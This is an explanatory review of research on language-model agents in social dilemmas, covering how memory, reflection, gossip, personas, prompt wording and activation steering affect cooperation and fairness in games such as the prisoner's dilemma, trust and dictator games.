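*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent learn from failure by reflecting on its attempts. An actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection step turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice, which may identify an early mistake that caused later ones. The program adds the advice to the actor's next prompt and usually keeps only the latest one to three pieces. In a text-based household simulation, an agent with this system completed 130 of 134 tasks. On a set of factual questions, written advice improved results by 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent its previous attempt.

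Unlike those tasks, a social dilemma has no right answer. Suppose two agents could have earned 3 points each by cooperating, but both defect and earn 1 each. An evaluator that counts only the agent's own points may rate defection as a success, because the agent would have earned 0 by cooperating alone. One that counts the total will rate it as a failure, because the pair lost 4 points, and one that checks only for inequality will detect no problem. The evaluator's criterion therefore introduces a separate motive, so an agent with a fair persona and a self-interested evaluator will keep receiving advice on how to earn more for itself.

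The other player may also be learning. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), self-reflection can become unstable when its target keeps changing. For example, the lesson "the other player always forgives" stops being true once the other player has written down "stop forgiving".

### Three rounds, five prompts

An invented example shows how much these designs can differ. In a game with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players cooperate in round 1. Only the other player defects in round 2, and only the agent defects in round 3.

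| Design | Before round 2 | Before round 3 | Before round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Round 1 | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
| Window of one round | Both cooperated | The other player defected against you | You defected against the other player |
| Summary | 3 points each | You have 3 points, the other player has 8 | One defection each, 8 points each |
| Retrieval of one memory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2, if it scores higher than round 3 |
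| Reflection | "Cooperation pays" | "This player exploits trust" | "Hitting back recovers my losses" |

An agent told to repay kindness with kindness should cooperate in round 4 with the one-round window, which shows only that it has just exploited a cooperator. With retrieval it may defect, because the only memory it sees is of being exploited. An agent told to keep payoffs equal would conclude from the summary that the players are level, but from the window that it is 5 points ahead. The reflection is the hardest of these records to correct, because a statement like "This player exploits trust" can stay in the prompt long after the round it was based on has been dropped.

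An agent might play differently when its log of past rounds is in a table than when the same log is in sentences. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* varies how memory is presented in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, along with the persona's format and the game's framing. Changing only the format of a payoff-maximizing persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's by 1 point.

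### When a long log confuses the model

Early experiments rarely lasted more than ten rounds, so they provided little evidence about long records. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. They gave the agents no persona and told them to get as many points as possible in the long run.

The sensible response to a program that always defects is to defect once the pattern is clear. Llama 2 began defecting consistently against such a program after about five to ten rounds. With the full log in its prompt, it then gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time. It kept defecting to the end when the prompt included only the last ten rounds. The other two models played the same way however many past rounds their prompts included.

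Fontana and colleagues attribute Llama 2's drift toward cooperation with a long memory to a general preference for cooperation, combined with difficulty in using long prompts. The cooperation rate alone could be misread as a sign that a long memory made the model more forgiving. Llama 2 also struggled to add up the points in the log, but it answered questions about the score almost perfectly when the prompt included running totals. Current models handle long prompts much better, so this failure is probably of historical interest, though including running totals is still an easy precaution.

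### The memory curse

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer games and found the opposite pattern. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with nine history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds. All seven models tested were open, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B.

They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims between 2 and 5 points and both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Each player is therefore tempted to claim slightly less than the other. In this trust game, both players move at once, so it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the usual game of sending and returning money.

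The prompt instructed each agent to maximize its total long-run payoff and gave a 99% probability of another round with the same players. It didn't mention fairness, but a selfish agent still had good reason to cooperate, as in GPT-5.2's repeated games with people. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 200 points, mutual defection earned each 100, and defecting against a cooperator earned 300. Over an average game of 100 rounds, steady cooperation would earn an agent about 20,000 points, compared with 10,200 for defecting at the start and meeting permanent retaliation. But retaliation requires memory, so if neither agent can see past rounds, defecting doesn't reduce later payoffs.

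The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
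| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 51 | 33 | 7 |

Models usually cooperated much more with a short history than with no history. As the history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations, a decline Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 90% or above with any history of two rounds or more. The same model could be in both groups, as the two rows for GPT-OSS-120B show.

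The 18 declines vary widely in size. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than 40 percentage points in eight combinations, but by only 3 for Mistral-7B in the trust game. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was mostly unaffected. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game at every history length from 1 to 80.

Very long memories may also reduce cooperation among people. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Shuangmei Ma and others found this effect in human players.

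### Why longer records can hurt

When agents see a longer record of past rounds, one defection can harm cooperation for longer. Suppose two agents trying to cooperate each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that the record contains at least one accidental defection is about 4% if it covers the last two rounds and about 80% if it covers the last 80. If the agents retaliate, their retaliation also enters the record and gives them more reasons to defect. Liu and colleagues proposed roughly this explanation and tested parts of it in four ways.

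In the trust game with an 80-round history, they first replaced the 78 oldest rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation and kept only the last two real ones. Cooperation rose from 2% to 88% for Llama-4-Scout, from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 3% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. The history was still 80 rounds long, so length alone can't explain the earlier collapse. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 42% when the invented history was entirely cooperative and 3% when it included defections.

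However, the invented rounds must have encouraged agents to cooperate, as well as removing bad memories. When agents saw only two real rounds, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 45% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 51%, far less than with the false record. Using such a record in practice would be dangerous, because an agent would trust a partner who had been cheating it for most of the game.

In another test, an agent that could see 2 rounds played the trust game against a copy that could see 80. With all five models, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. For example, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32% of the time with the short memory and 4% with the long one. But the short-memory agent was always player 1, and the game gives the two players different payoffs, so the roles may have contributed to the gap.

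Liu and colleagues also claim that long-memory agents spread distrust through groups in the public goods game, but their results are mixed. Replacing one of three short-memory agents with a long-memory agent lowered cooperation from 47% to 28% for GPT-OSS-20B but raised it from 83% to 89% for Llama-4-Scout.

Removing written reasoning often increased cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with an 80-round history cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its move. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use the reasoning to list past defections, which they then use to justify retaliation.

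But they chose the game with the largest drop for each model, and reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. With the same history length, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in every round of the traveler's dilemma when it reasoned and in only 67% when it didn't. The curse can also occur without reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B didn't reason, its cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% to 2% as the history grew from 2 rounds to 80.

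In the last test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further (fine-tuned it) on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about future consequences from the public goods game. With an 80-round history, the model's contributions in that game then rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Cooperation also rose in games outside the training data: from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

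Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their reasoning rather than the move that followed, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned simply to cooperate, as the researchers partly concede. The tests can't rule this out because the fine-tuned agents played only copies of themselves, and an agent that always cooperated would have scored just as well. A few games against a program that always defects would have helped test this, since an agent that takes future rounds into account should stop cooperating with it.

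The study's analysis of wording has a similar weakness. With a history of 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the counted terms in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34% in the others. But the forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperat", which an agent is likely to write once it has decided to cooperate. The opposing list includes "consistently", which Llama-4-Scout used to describe a long run of mutual cooperation.

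### Gossip as a source of reputation

An agent that never meets the same player twice gains little from its own memory but can learn from other players' experience. Reciprocity then becomes indirect, meaning players help those who have helped others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with eight models in a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. Players alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice.

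All the agents had instructions to maximize their own long-run payoff. Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated. Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient gossip about the donor by sending everyone a message in one of five tones, including praise, mockery and criticism. Donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%.

A selfish agent should donate if doing so leads someone else to donate to it in the next round, and if it values that round enough. The discount factor γ is the value of a point next round compared with a point now. Giving up 1 point now for 5 points next round is worthwhile if 5γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode behaved accordingly, donating 0% of the time when γ was 0.1, 80% when it was 0.5, and 100% when it was 0.99. GPT-4o mini donated at least 99% of the time in all three cases, even though a selfish agent should not donate when γ is 0.1.

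The messages conveyed more than a simple rating would. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's donation rate fell from 98% to 20%. It recovered to 99% once the prompt explained that 1 was a positive signal. The explanation helped Qwen3-235B less. Its donation rate was 69% with full messages, 19% with unexplained numbers and 36% with explained ones.

Gossip can also be false. In one published example, a recipient running on Qwen3-235B told the group that a donor had defected when the donor had given. Agents can compare such messages with their own experience, and donations remained common despite the false gossip. Most models also did better than a pair of attackers who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else.

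### What reflection adds

The agents in the donation game also had a reflection module. After reviewing the gossip and their own experience, they wrote a note on how best to pursue their goal, which the program saved for later rounds. Zhu and colleagues ran the game again with the gossip but without this module.

| Model | Donation rate with reflection | Donation rate without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 100% | 100% |
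| o4-mini | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weaker reasoners need reflection to avoid constant defection, while strong ones don't. The results for Kimi and Qwen fit this conclusion, but those for the chat models don't. The study doesn't class Llama 4 Maverick or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as strong reasoners, yet both donated more without reflection. It also classes Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models everywhere else.

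Gemini's rate also rose to 91% when Zhu and colleagues removed a different part of the prompt, an explanation of the game's equilibria. Its low rate with the full prompt may therefore be due to chance, since there were only five runs, or to the prompt being too long for it. The safest conclusion is that gossip accounted for most of the effect, and that reflection can help one model and hinder another.

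The question that a reflection answers may matter more than whether the agent reflects at all. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, built GPT-4o agents from separate modules, each of which asked the model a question and passed its answer to the final decision. Every agent had a memory of past events and a summary of them. Cross and colleagues then added or removed four modules:

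- a persona, with a question about the agent's approach to "trust and fairness" versus maximizing its own payoff
- theory of mind, which asked what kind of person the partner was and how they might respond
- strategic reflection, which asked for the best way to maximize long-term earnings
- emotional reflection, which asked how the agent felt about the situation

The aim was to find the smallest set of modules that reproduced two earlier experiments on people. In one, a bystander could pay $2 to take $6 from a selfish player, and then played a trust game with a newcomer. Agents without personas always punished. Of the agents with personas and theory of mind, 65% punished when the newcomer would find out and 49% when the choice stayed private.

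Newcomers sent 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, a smaller gap than among people (62% and 45%). Without the theory-of-mind module, they sent about 48% to both. With or without the module, their prompts included whether their partner had punished, but this affected what they sent only when another question directed them to think about their partner.

The other experiment was a public goods game in which groups of four changed every round. In some conditions, players could pass gossip to a person's future partners, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone. People contributed less as the rounds went on, unless they could exclude others. Agents with only personas and theory of mind didn't show this decline. When strategic reflection was added, agents' contributions declined in the basic game and were highest when exclusion was possible, as people's were. With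 gossip alone, the agents' contributions stayed level, while people's declined.

Emotional reflection worsened the match with known results. Contributions rose over time in every condition and were higher with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion. Asking about earnings thus led to more free riding in the basic game, while asking about feelings led to more giving. Since Cross and colleagues chose the modules by how well they matched known results, the successful combination could be overfitted, although it also reproduced the main findings of the punishment experiment.

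### Remembering and being fair

Most of the cooperation in these experiments is reciprocity, and much of it is selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues ran, Gemma-3-12B was told to maximize its own payoff, and it cooperated 3% of the time with no history and 100% with one round of history. Memory allowed it to reward and retaliate but gave it no concern for the other player. When the donation game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, although an agent that cared about the recipients would still have had a reason to donate.

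Memory could still help an agent told to be fair. An agent can't take turns without knowing whose turn it is, and it can't equalize earnings over a whole game without the totals. A short memory window that helps an agent forgive may also keep it from noticing that it has taken more than its share for 50 rounds. A designer could combine a two-round window with running totals, so that the agent sees the overall balance without rereading every defection. None of these experiments tested that combination with a fairness instruction.

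None of the studies described here varied memory or reflection while telling the agent to be fair. Liu and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all gave their agents self-interested goals. Cross and colleagues came closer by using a persona module that prompted each agent to weigh fairness against its own payoff. But they let the agent decide how to balance them, and they never removed the memory, so they couldn't measure how memory and the persona module interacted.

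The missing experiment would give agents the same fairness instruction but histories of either 2 or 80 rounds, then have each agent play a dictator game with the same partner. Dictators have nothing to gain from reciprocity, so the agents' gifts would show whether the longer history had weakened the instructed motive or only made them more cautious.

The fair agents that Wang and colleagues tested on students had both a fairness persona and a record of past rounds, but they met a new partner every round, so they could not repay or forgive a partner for earlier moves.

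## Whether an instructed motive carries over to other games

An agent told to care about fairness might give half the money as a dictator, reject a low offer as a responder and contribute to a public good. It may be acting on one motive in all three games, or it may have learned what a fair person usually does in each. These two possibilities lead to different choices when the usual fair move conflicts with the motive. The difference matters to anyone who tests an agent in one game and then uses it in another.

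The early role experiments provide some evidence of carry-over. Phelps and Russell tested five groups of roles, which ranked in the same order, from altruistic down to competitive, in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. But matching orders are a weak test, and counting generous moves isn't much better, because the same motive can require different moves. For example, a player who wants equality should share when ahead but give nothing when behind. A better method is to infer the weights that would explain the moves.

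### From moves to motives

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts do this with their Preference-Behavior Model. One part of the model describes what an agent values, and the other describes how imperfectly it chooses. With shorter symbols than theirs, the first part is

U = [m·((1 − a)X + aY) − q·|X − Y| + e·E] / 10, where m + |q| + e = 1

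X is the agent's total payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that never adds to anyone's earnings. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. The weight on equality is q, which is negative for an agent that likes inequality, and e is the weight on the environment. When a and e are zero and m and q are positive, the model reduces to the Fehr-Schmidt formula with the same penalty, q/m, for being behind as for being ahead, so it can't represent someone who resents being behind but doesn't mind being ahead.

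The second part allows for five imperfections. The agent may choose inconsistently among moves, discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat or avoid its last move, or occasionally pick at random. Each combination of weights and imperfections gives every possible move a probability. The researchers estimate both parts together by looking for combinations that make the agent's actual moves likely.

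An invented example shows why the second part is needed. In a two-round public goods game, each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner's contribution in round 2 copies the agent's in round 1. The agent considers only monetary payoffs, with a weight of a = 0.25 on the partner's and 0.75 on its own. If it considers only the current round, contributing a token is worth 0.75(−0.4) + 0.25(0.8) = −0.1, so it contributes nothing and looks selfish. If it also considers round 2, each token it contributes leaves both players 0.4 better off because the partner copies the contribution, so it contributes everything in round 1.

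A completely selfish agent that planned ahead would also contribute everything in round 1, so contributing nothing here is a sign of short planning rather than selfishness. A one-round game can test for selfishness separately, because there are no later rounds to plan for. If a token returns 0.9 to each player, contributing it is worth 0.75(−0.1) + 0.25(0.9) = 0.15 to this agent and −0.1 to a selfish one.

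### Twenty-four personas in three games

Abels and colleagues used Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with about 30 billion parameters. Each agent played against a scripted partner whose rule appeared in the prompt. Besides a public goods game, the agents played a collective-risk dilemma, in which players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them, and a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both players draw on a shared stock that regrows unless they run it down too far. Games lasted one to five rounds. Each game had 500 scenarios with different returns, partners and starting positions. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harmed the environment, so concern for the partner conflicted with concern for nature.

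The 24 personas were short paragraphs about what the agent valued. One described an agent that cared only about its own payoff, another an agent that cared about its own payoff and equality, and a third an agent that cared only about equality, "even if doing so lowers the material outcomes of one or both sides". That clause removes the ambiguity that Horton and colleagues ran into when they told agents to care only about fairness. In other personas, the agent valued the partner's payoff, the environment or inequality. One persona described an agent indifferent to everything, so it has no target and the comparisons exclude it. Control agents had no persona.

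The same agents also took 15 standard preference tests, including the Slider Measure, simple dictator choices and decisions about paying to retire pollution permits. Ten of the tests came from earlier research and five were new.

The table compares the intended weights with the average estimates. Each row pools several personas or models, so it can hide differences between them.

| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from tests |
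|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Equality (q), inequality-seeking | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment (e) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment (e) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Agents told to care only about equality followed that instruction almost perfectly. A stock response such as "contribute half" could not have produced this, because the right contribution depends on who starts ahead and by how much. In a one-round game with the returns of 0.6 and 0.8 from above and a partner who contributes nothing, an agent that starts 10 tokens ahead should contribute 8 to close the gap. An agent that starts 10 behind should contribute nothing, because every token would widen the gap. Starting gaps in the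 experiment ran up to 30 tokens in either direction.

The mixed instructions worked less precisely. On average, agents with an intended money weight of one third played almost the same way as those with a weight of one half. The agents weren't clearly disobeying their instructions. The persona that combines self-interest with equality says that the agent cares deeply about both and will give up some money for "sufficiently greater equality". The researchers translated this into equal weights, but a reader could reasonably choose others.

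In the tests, agents told to care only about money gave it a weight of 0.63 instead of 1. Their persona texts don't mention the environment, which control agents weighted heavily in the same tests, so the shortfall probably came from the models' default concern for nature. If so, an instruction may not override considerations that it doesn't explicitly rule out.

Under the environmental persona, the average weight depended heavily on the game. It was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The rules of that game may partly explain the low weight. Its shared stock can refill up to its limit, so an agent can sometimes take from it without leaving the environment worse off.

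### From tests to games, and from game to game

Without a persona, all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. The weight on equality was close to zero in both.

Abels and colleagues checked whether poor planning was responsible by looking only at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. Weights estimated from the tests still predicted that the agent would earn less than it did. One explanation they didn't test is that the game prompts reveal the partner's rule, whereas the recipients in the tests follow no such rule. An agent told that its partner always contributes five tokens may conclude that it is playing with a script and see no reason to care what the script earns.

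Estimates from one game carried over to another much better. Across the personas, they usually tracked the estimates in a second game about as closely as the intended weights did. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since both games used the same persona texts and the extreme personas are easy to tell apart. But the estimates from another game sometimes tracked more closely than the intended weights, especially for equality. The agents' departures from the intended weights must therefore partly recur from game to game, which suggests that a model interprets a given persona fairly consistently, even where its interpretation differs from the researchers'.

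The fitted model could also predict moves in a game that was not used to fit it. It usually predicted the agent's actual move at least as often as a benchmark that acted perfectly on the intended weights. This was true in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, but Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma was an exception. However, the benchmark never makes mistakes, so it is easy to beat when the agents do. A benchmark that combined the intended weights with the imperfections estimated in the first game would be harder to beat, and would show whether the estimated motives themselves improve predictions after a transfer.

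Within each game, the researchers compared the full model with a version that fixed the weights at their intended values and re-estimated only the imperfections. The full model predicted new scenarios better in all three games, so agents' departures from their instructions were systematic and not just noise. But the method can't uniquely separate motives from mistakes, and each persona and game had only one wording.

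### The same game in other words

That last limitation could be serious. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, changing the story and style but keeping the payoffs identical. An agent with a fixed goal that depends only on payoffs should play all 40 versions of a game the same way, if that goal singles out one best way to play.

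Researchers first fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's move from the payoffs in some versions of a game. They then applied it to a new version and compared it with a formula fitted to that version directly. They scored the difference from 0, when the two formulas agree fully, to 1. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for two strategic games. The formulas transferred worst in the games used to study fairness, where the difference averaged 0.46 for public goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and 0.53 for both dictator and trust games.

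These numbers probably overstate the practical problem, because they come from a worst-case measure that can count two predictions as completely different even if they are only slightly apart. Dong and colleagues also found that adding the wording to a prediction based on payoffs explained only about 8% more of the variation in moves without chain-of-thought and 3% more with it. Chain-of-thought also lowered the worst-case measure overall, from 0.37 to 0.33, but raised it in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the models reasoned about the fairness of the particular story.

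Most of the models were small or fairly old, and none had an instructed motive. A clear instruction might make play more consistent across wordings by supplying the motive that the story would otherwise suggest. Giving the 40 versions to agents with the equality persona would test this.

### When "generous" changes the standard

A persona may also affect judgments about fairness differently from moves. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, had models judge divisions of ten items among four people. The items can't be split and each person values them differently, so there are several standards that a division might meet:

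- It is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own.
- It is proportional if everybody gets at least a quarter of the total, by their own valuation.
- It meets the weaker maximin standard if everybody gets at least what they could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and receiving the worst one.

In one example, one of four pirates values all the items at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which the pirate values at $73 together. This share is proportional because it exceeds a quarter of the total, or $59. The division would still not be envy-free if the pirate valued another pirate's bundle at $90.

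The researchers added a sentence making the agent either "a generous person who cares about the well-being of others" or a selfish one, then asked whether it found its share acceptable or would rather swap. The generous sentence tended to raise acceptance of shares that met only weaker standards, such as the maximin one, but on some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered acceptance of some better shares. The selfish sentence also had mixed effects. These results don't fit a change in one underlying taste for fairness, which should have moved acceptance in one direction.

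Some of this makes sense, since a generous person may be content with little, because that leaves more for the others, and may object to receiving half of everything. It is less clear why generosity should make an envy-free division less acceptable. As with the D-Factor responders, the sentence does not specify what such a person would do. The question is also ambiguous here, because a share can be acceptable to its owner without being fair to everyone.

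Even without a persona, the question a model was asked affected whether it applied a fairness standard. Han, Hosseini and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models often checked it for proportionality, or for envy if they were given everyone's valuations. When asked whether they wanted to swap bundles, their reasoning was mainly about their own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases, except when the division was already envy-free.

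### Stable preferences, role-play or a learned mapping

Researchers disagree about what such results show. One reading is that a language model has stable preferences of its own, which tests can measure and instructions can adjust. The best evidence for this is that models' choices between pairs of outcomes are often highly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on choices among 500 outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study found coherent rankings, which held up under translation and rewording and were more coherent in more capable models.

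But a model can choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that the rankings of seven models predicted 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and work done when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

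Outcomes had some effect, since the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Writing tasks are also very different from economic games. Still, the experiment shows that an explicit instruction can affect behavior where a measured preference doesn't.

Measured preferences also shift with the task. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. Fairness against self-interest is a trade-off of this kind, though Trhlik and colleagues didn't study it.

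Models' own scores on the Slider Measure show the same instability in social preferences, shifting with the prompt and the order of the options. When Saponara and colleagues reversed the options, the average score fell for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but rose for GPT-5.4. Still, all the averages stayed between 8° and 37°, well within the human range, so the scores aren't arbitrary.

A second reading is that the agent plays a role, acting as the character in the prompt would until the prompt changes. This easily explains how one model can go from favoring equality to favoring inequality in the same experiment, and why calling a model a "world-class" writer improves its essays. Trhlik and colleagues therefore expect personas to cause changes, and find it more surprising that an ordinary writing task does too. Role-play explains less well why a generous character should become harder to satisfy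 with an envy-free share.

On the third reading, the model has learned from human writing which moves tend to follow from a described motive, and it applies this to whatever motive the prompt supplies. The best evidence is that the models Saponara and colleagues tested moved in the right direction when given a person's profile, despite having no stable scores of their own. Manning and Horton infer something similar because their prompts kept working in new games only when they described a relevant motive. Developers probably didn't teach the models these links between motives and moves on purpose.

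The third reading fits the instructed agents best, although it overlaps with role-play, since an actor also needs to know how a character would behave. It explains why clear motives such as pure equality carry over well, why vague mixtures carry over less clearly, and why a motive may work in one game but weaken in another where the model can't tell what the motive requires. The models could still have weak preferences of their own, which show up when the prompt doesn't specify a motive.

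| Reading | For simulating people | For delegating decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | One model resembles one person, and its own tastes will bias every persona | Measure the preferences once, then watch for conflicts with the user's |
| Role-play | One model can play a whole population, with a risk of caricature | Keep the role in view, and check that other text in the prompt can't replace it |
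| Learned mapping | Supply measured human motives, and compare the results with people in each new kind of game | State the trade-offs, and test the agent on the decisions it will actually make |

Delegation is harder than simulation because the user can't list every situation in advance. Dong and colleagues compare delegation to an incomplete contract, in which one party relies on the other to fill the gaps as intended. If a simulation fills a gap badly, a later experiment on people may correct the prediction, but an agent may already have signed an agreement for the user by the time the mistake is found.

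An agent can also apply a standard too strictly. Most of the models in *Fair Like Us?* were stricter than people, and the advanced reasoning models almost never accepted a share that met only a weaker standard, while people accepted about half of such shares. When items can't be split, an envy-free division often doesn't exist. If none exists, an agent that insists on one will reject every offer, including some its user would gladly have accepted.

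## Alternatives to instructing: steering, fine-tuning and changing the game

Habits a model acquired in training can weaken the effect of an instruction. In Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games, agents nearly always chose strategies consistent with their assigned motive, but agents assigned greedy or selfless motives still fell short of the expected outcomes. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models to cooperate. When prompting falls short, a user can instead adjust the model's internal activity, train the model further, or change the game's rules so that agents benefit from cooperating.

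### Finding a direction for generosity

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model works on its answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies such vectors to strategies in games. It builds on work from 2023 that called the technique activation addition.

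One way to find a steering vector is to run two prompts that differ in a single word and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* did this with its "generous" and "selfish" dictators, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The generous dictator gave 49.1%, the selfish one 22.1%, and a dictator prompted with neither word 46.4%.

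The raw difference mixes together everything that changes with the word. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. They narrowed the features down in four steps:

1. They measured how far the difference between the two prompts pointed in the direction of each feature.
2. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which varied the sum, the wording or the adjectives, and kept only features that ranked high in every pair and always pointed the same way.
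3. They took the 2,048 strongest, about one in 4,000 of the model's features.
4. They sorted these by whether they were more active on quick judgments or on multi-step reasoning, and set aside those without a clear leaning, which left 655.

To check that the features affected giving, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and swapped in feature values from the opposite prompt. Swapping the 655 features had nearly the same effect as swapping all 2,048. Under the generous prompt, swapping only the reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgment features and 0.6 for an equal number of randomly chosen leftover features.

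They then combined the 655 features into a vector that works without either persona:

h′ = h + α · Σ Δf_i d_i

Here h is a layer's activations, d_i is the direction of feature i, and Δf_i is how much more active that feature was under the generous prompt than under the selfish one. The strength α is positive for more generosity and negative for less.

Although the vector came only from the dictator game, it also changed play in other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% of the sender's money to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with α = 1 and fell with α = −1.

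Steering towards generosity also made responders demand a higher minimum offer. A preference for equal shares could explain this better than generosity, which gives a responder no reason to demand more. The vector may also partly encode a tendency to answer with larger numbers, since all nine pairs of prompts asked for the amount going to the other player.

The researchers tried to rule this out with three numerical puzzles, and steering barely changed the answers. But a puzzle has a correct answer, which may keep the model's answer from shifting. Asking dictators how much they want to keep would be a better test, because a vector for generosity should lower the amount they keep.

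### Steering against prompting in the ultimatum game

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering with prompting. Forty agents running on Llama-3.3-70B responded to offers of between 10 and 90 tokens out of 100. With a neutral persona, the agents began accepting once offers exceeded about 30 tokens, but with an altruistic persona they accepted offers as low as 10.

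In the first steering condition, the researchers kept the persona neutral and boosted a single feature, labeled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". They picked it from 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had extracted and labeled. They report that boosting it also changed the agents' responses.

For the second steering condition, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the agent will accept. The probe's weights define a direction. By adding more or less of it to the activations, they could set the acceptance threshold at chosen points between 30 and 60 tokens.

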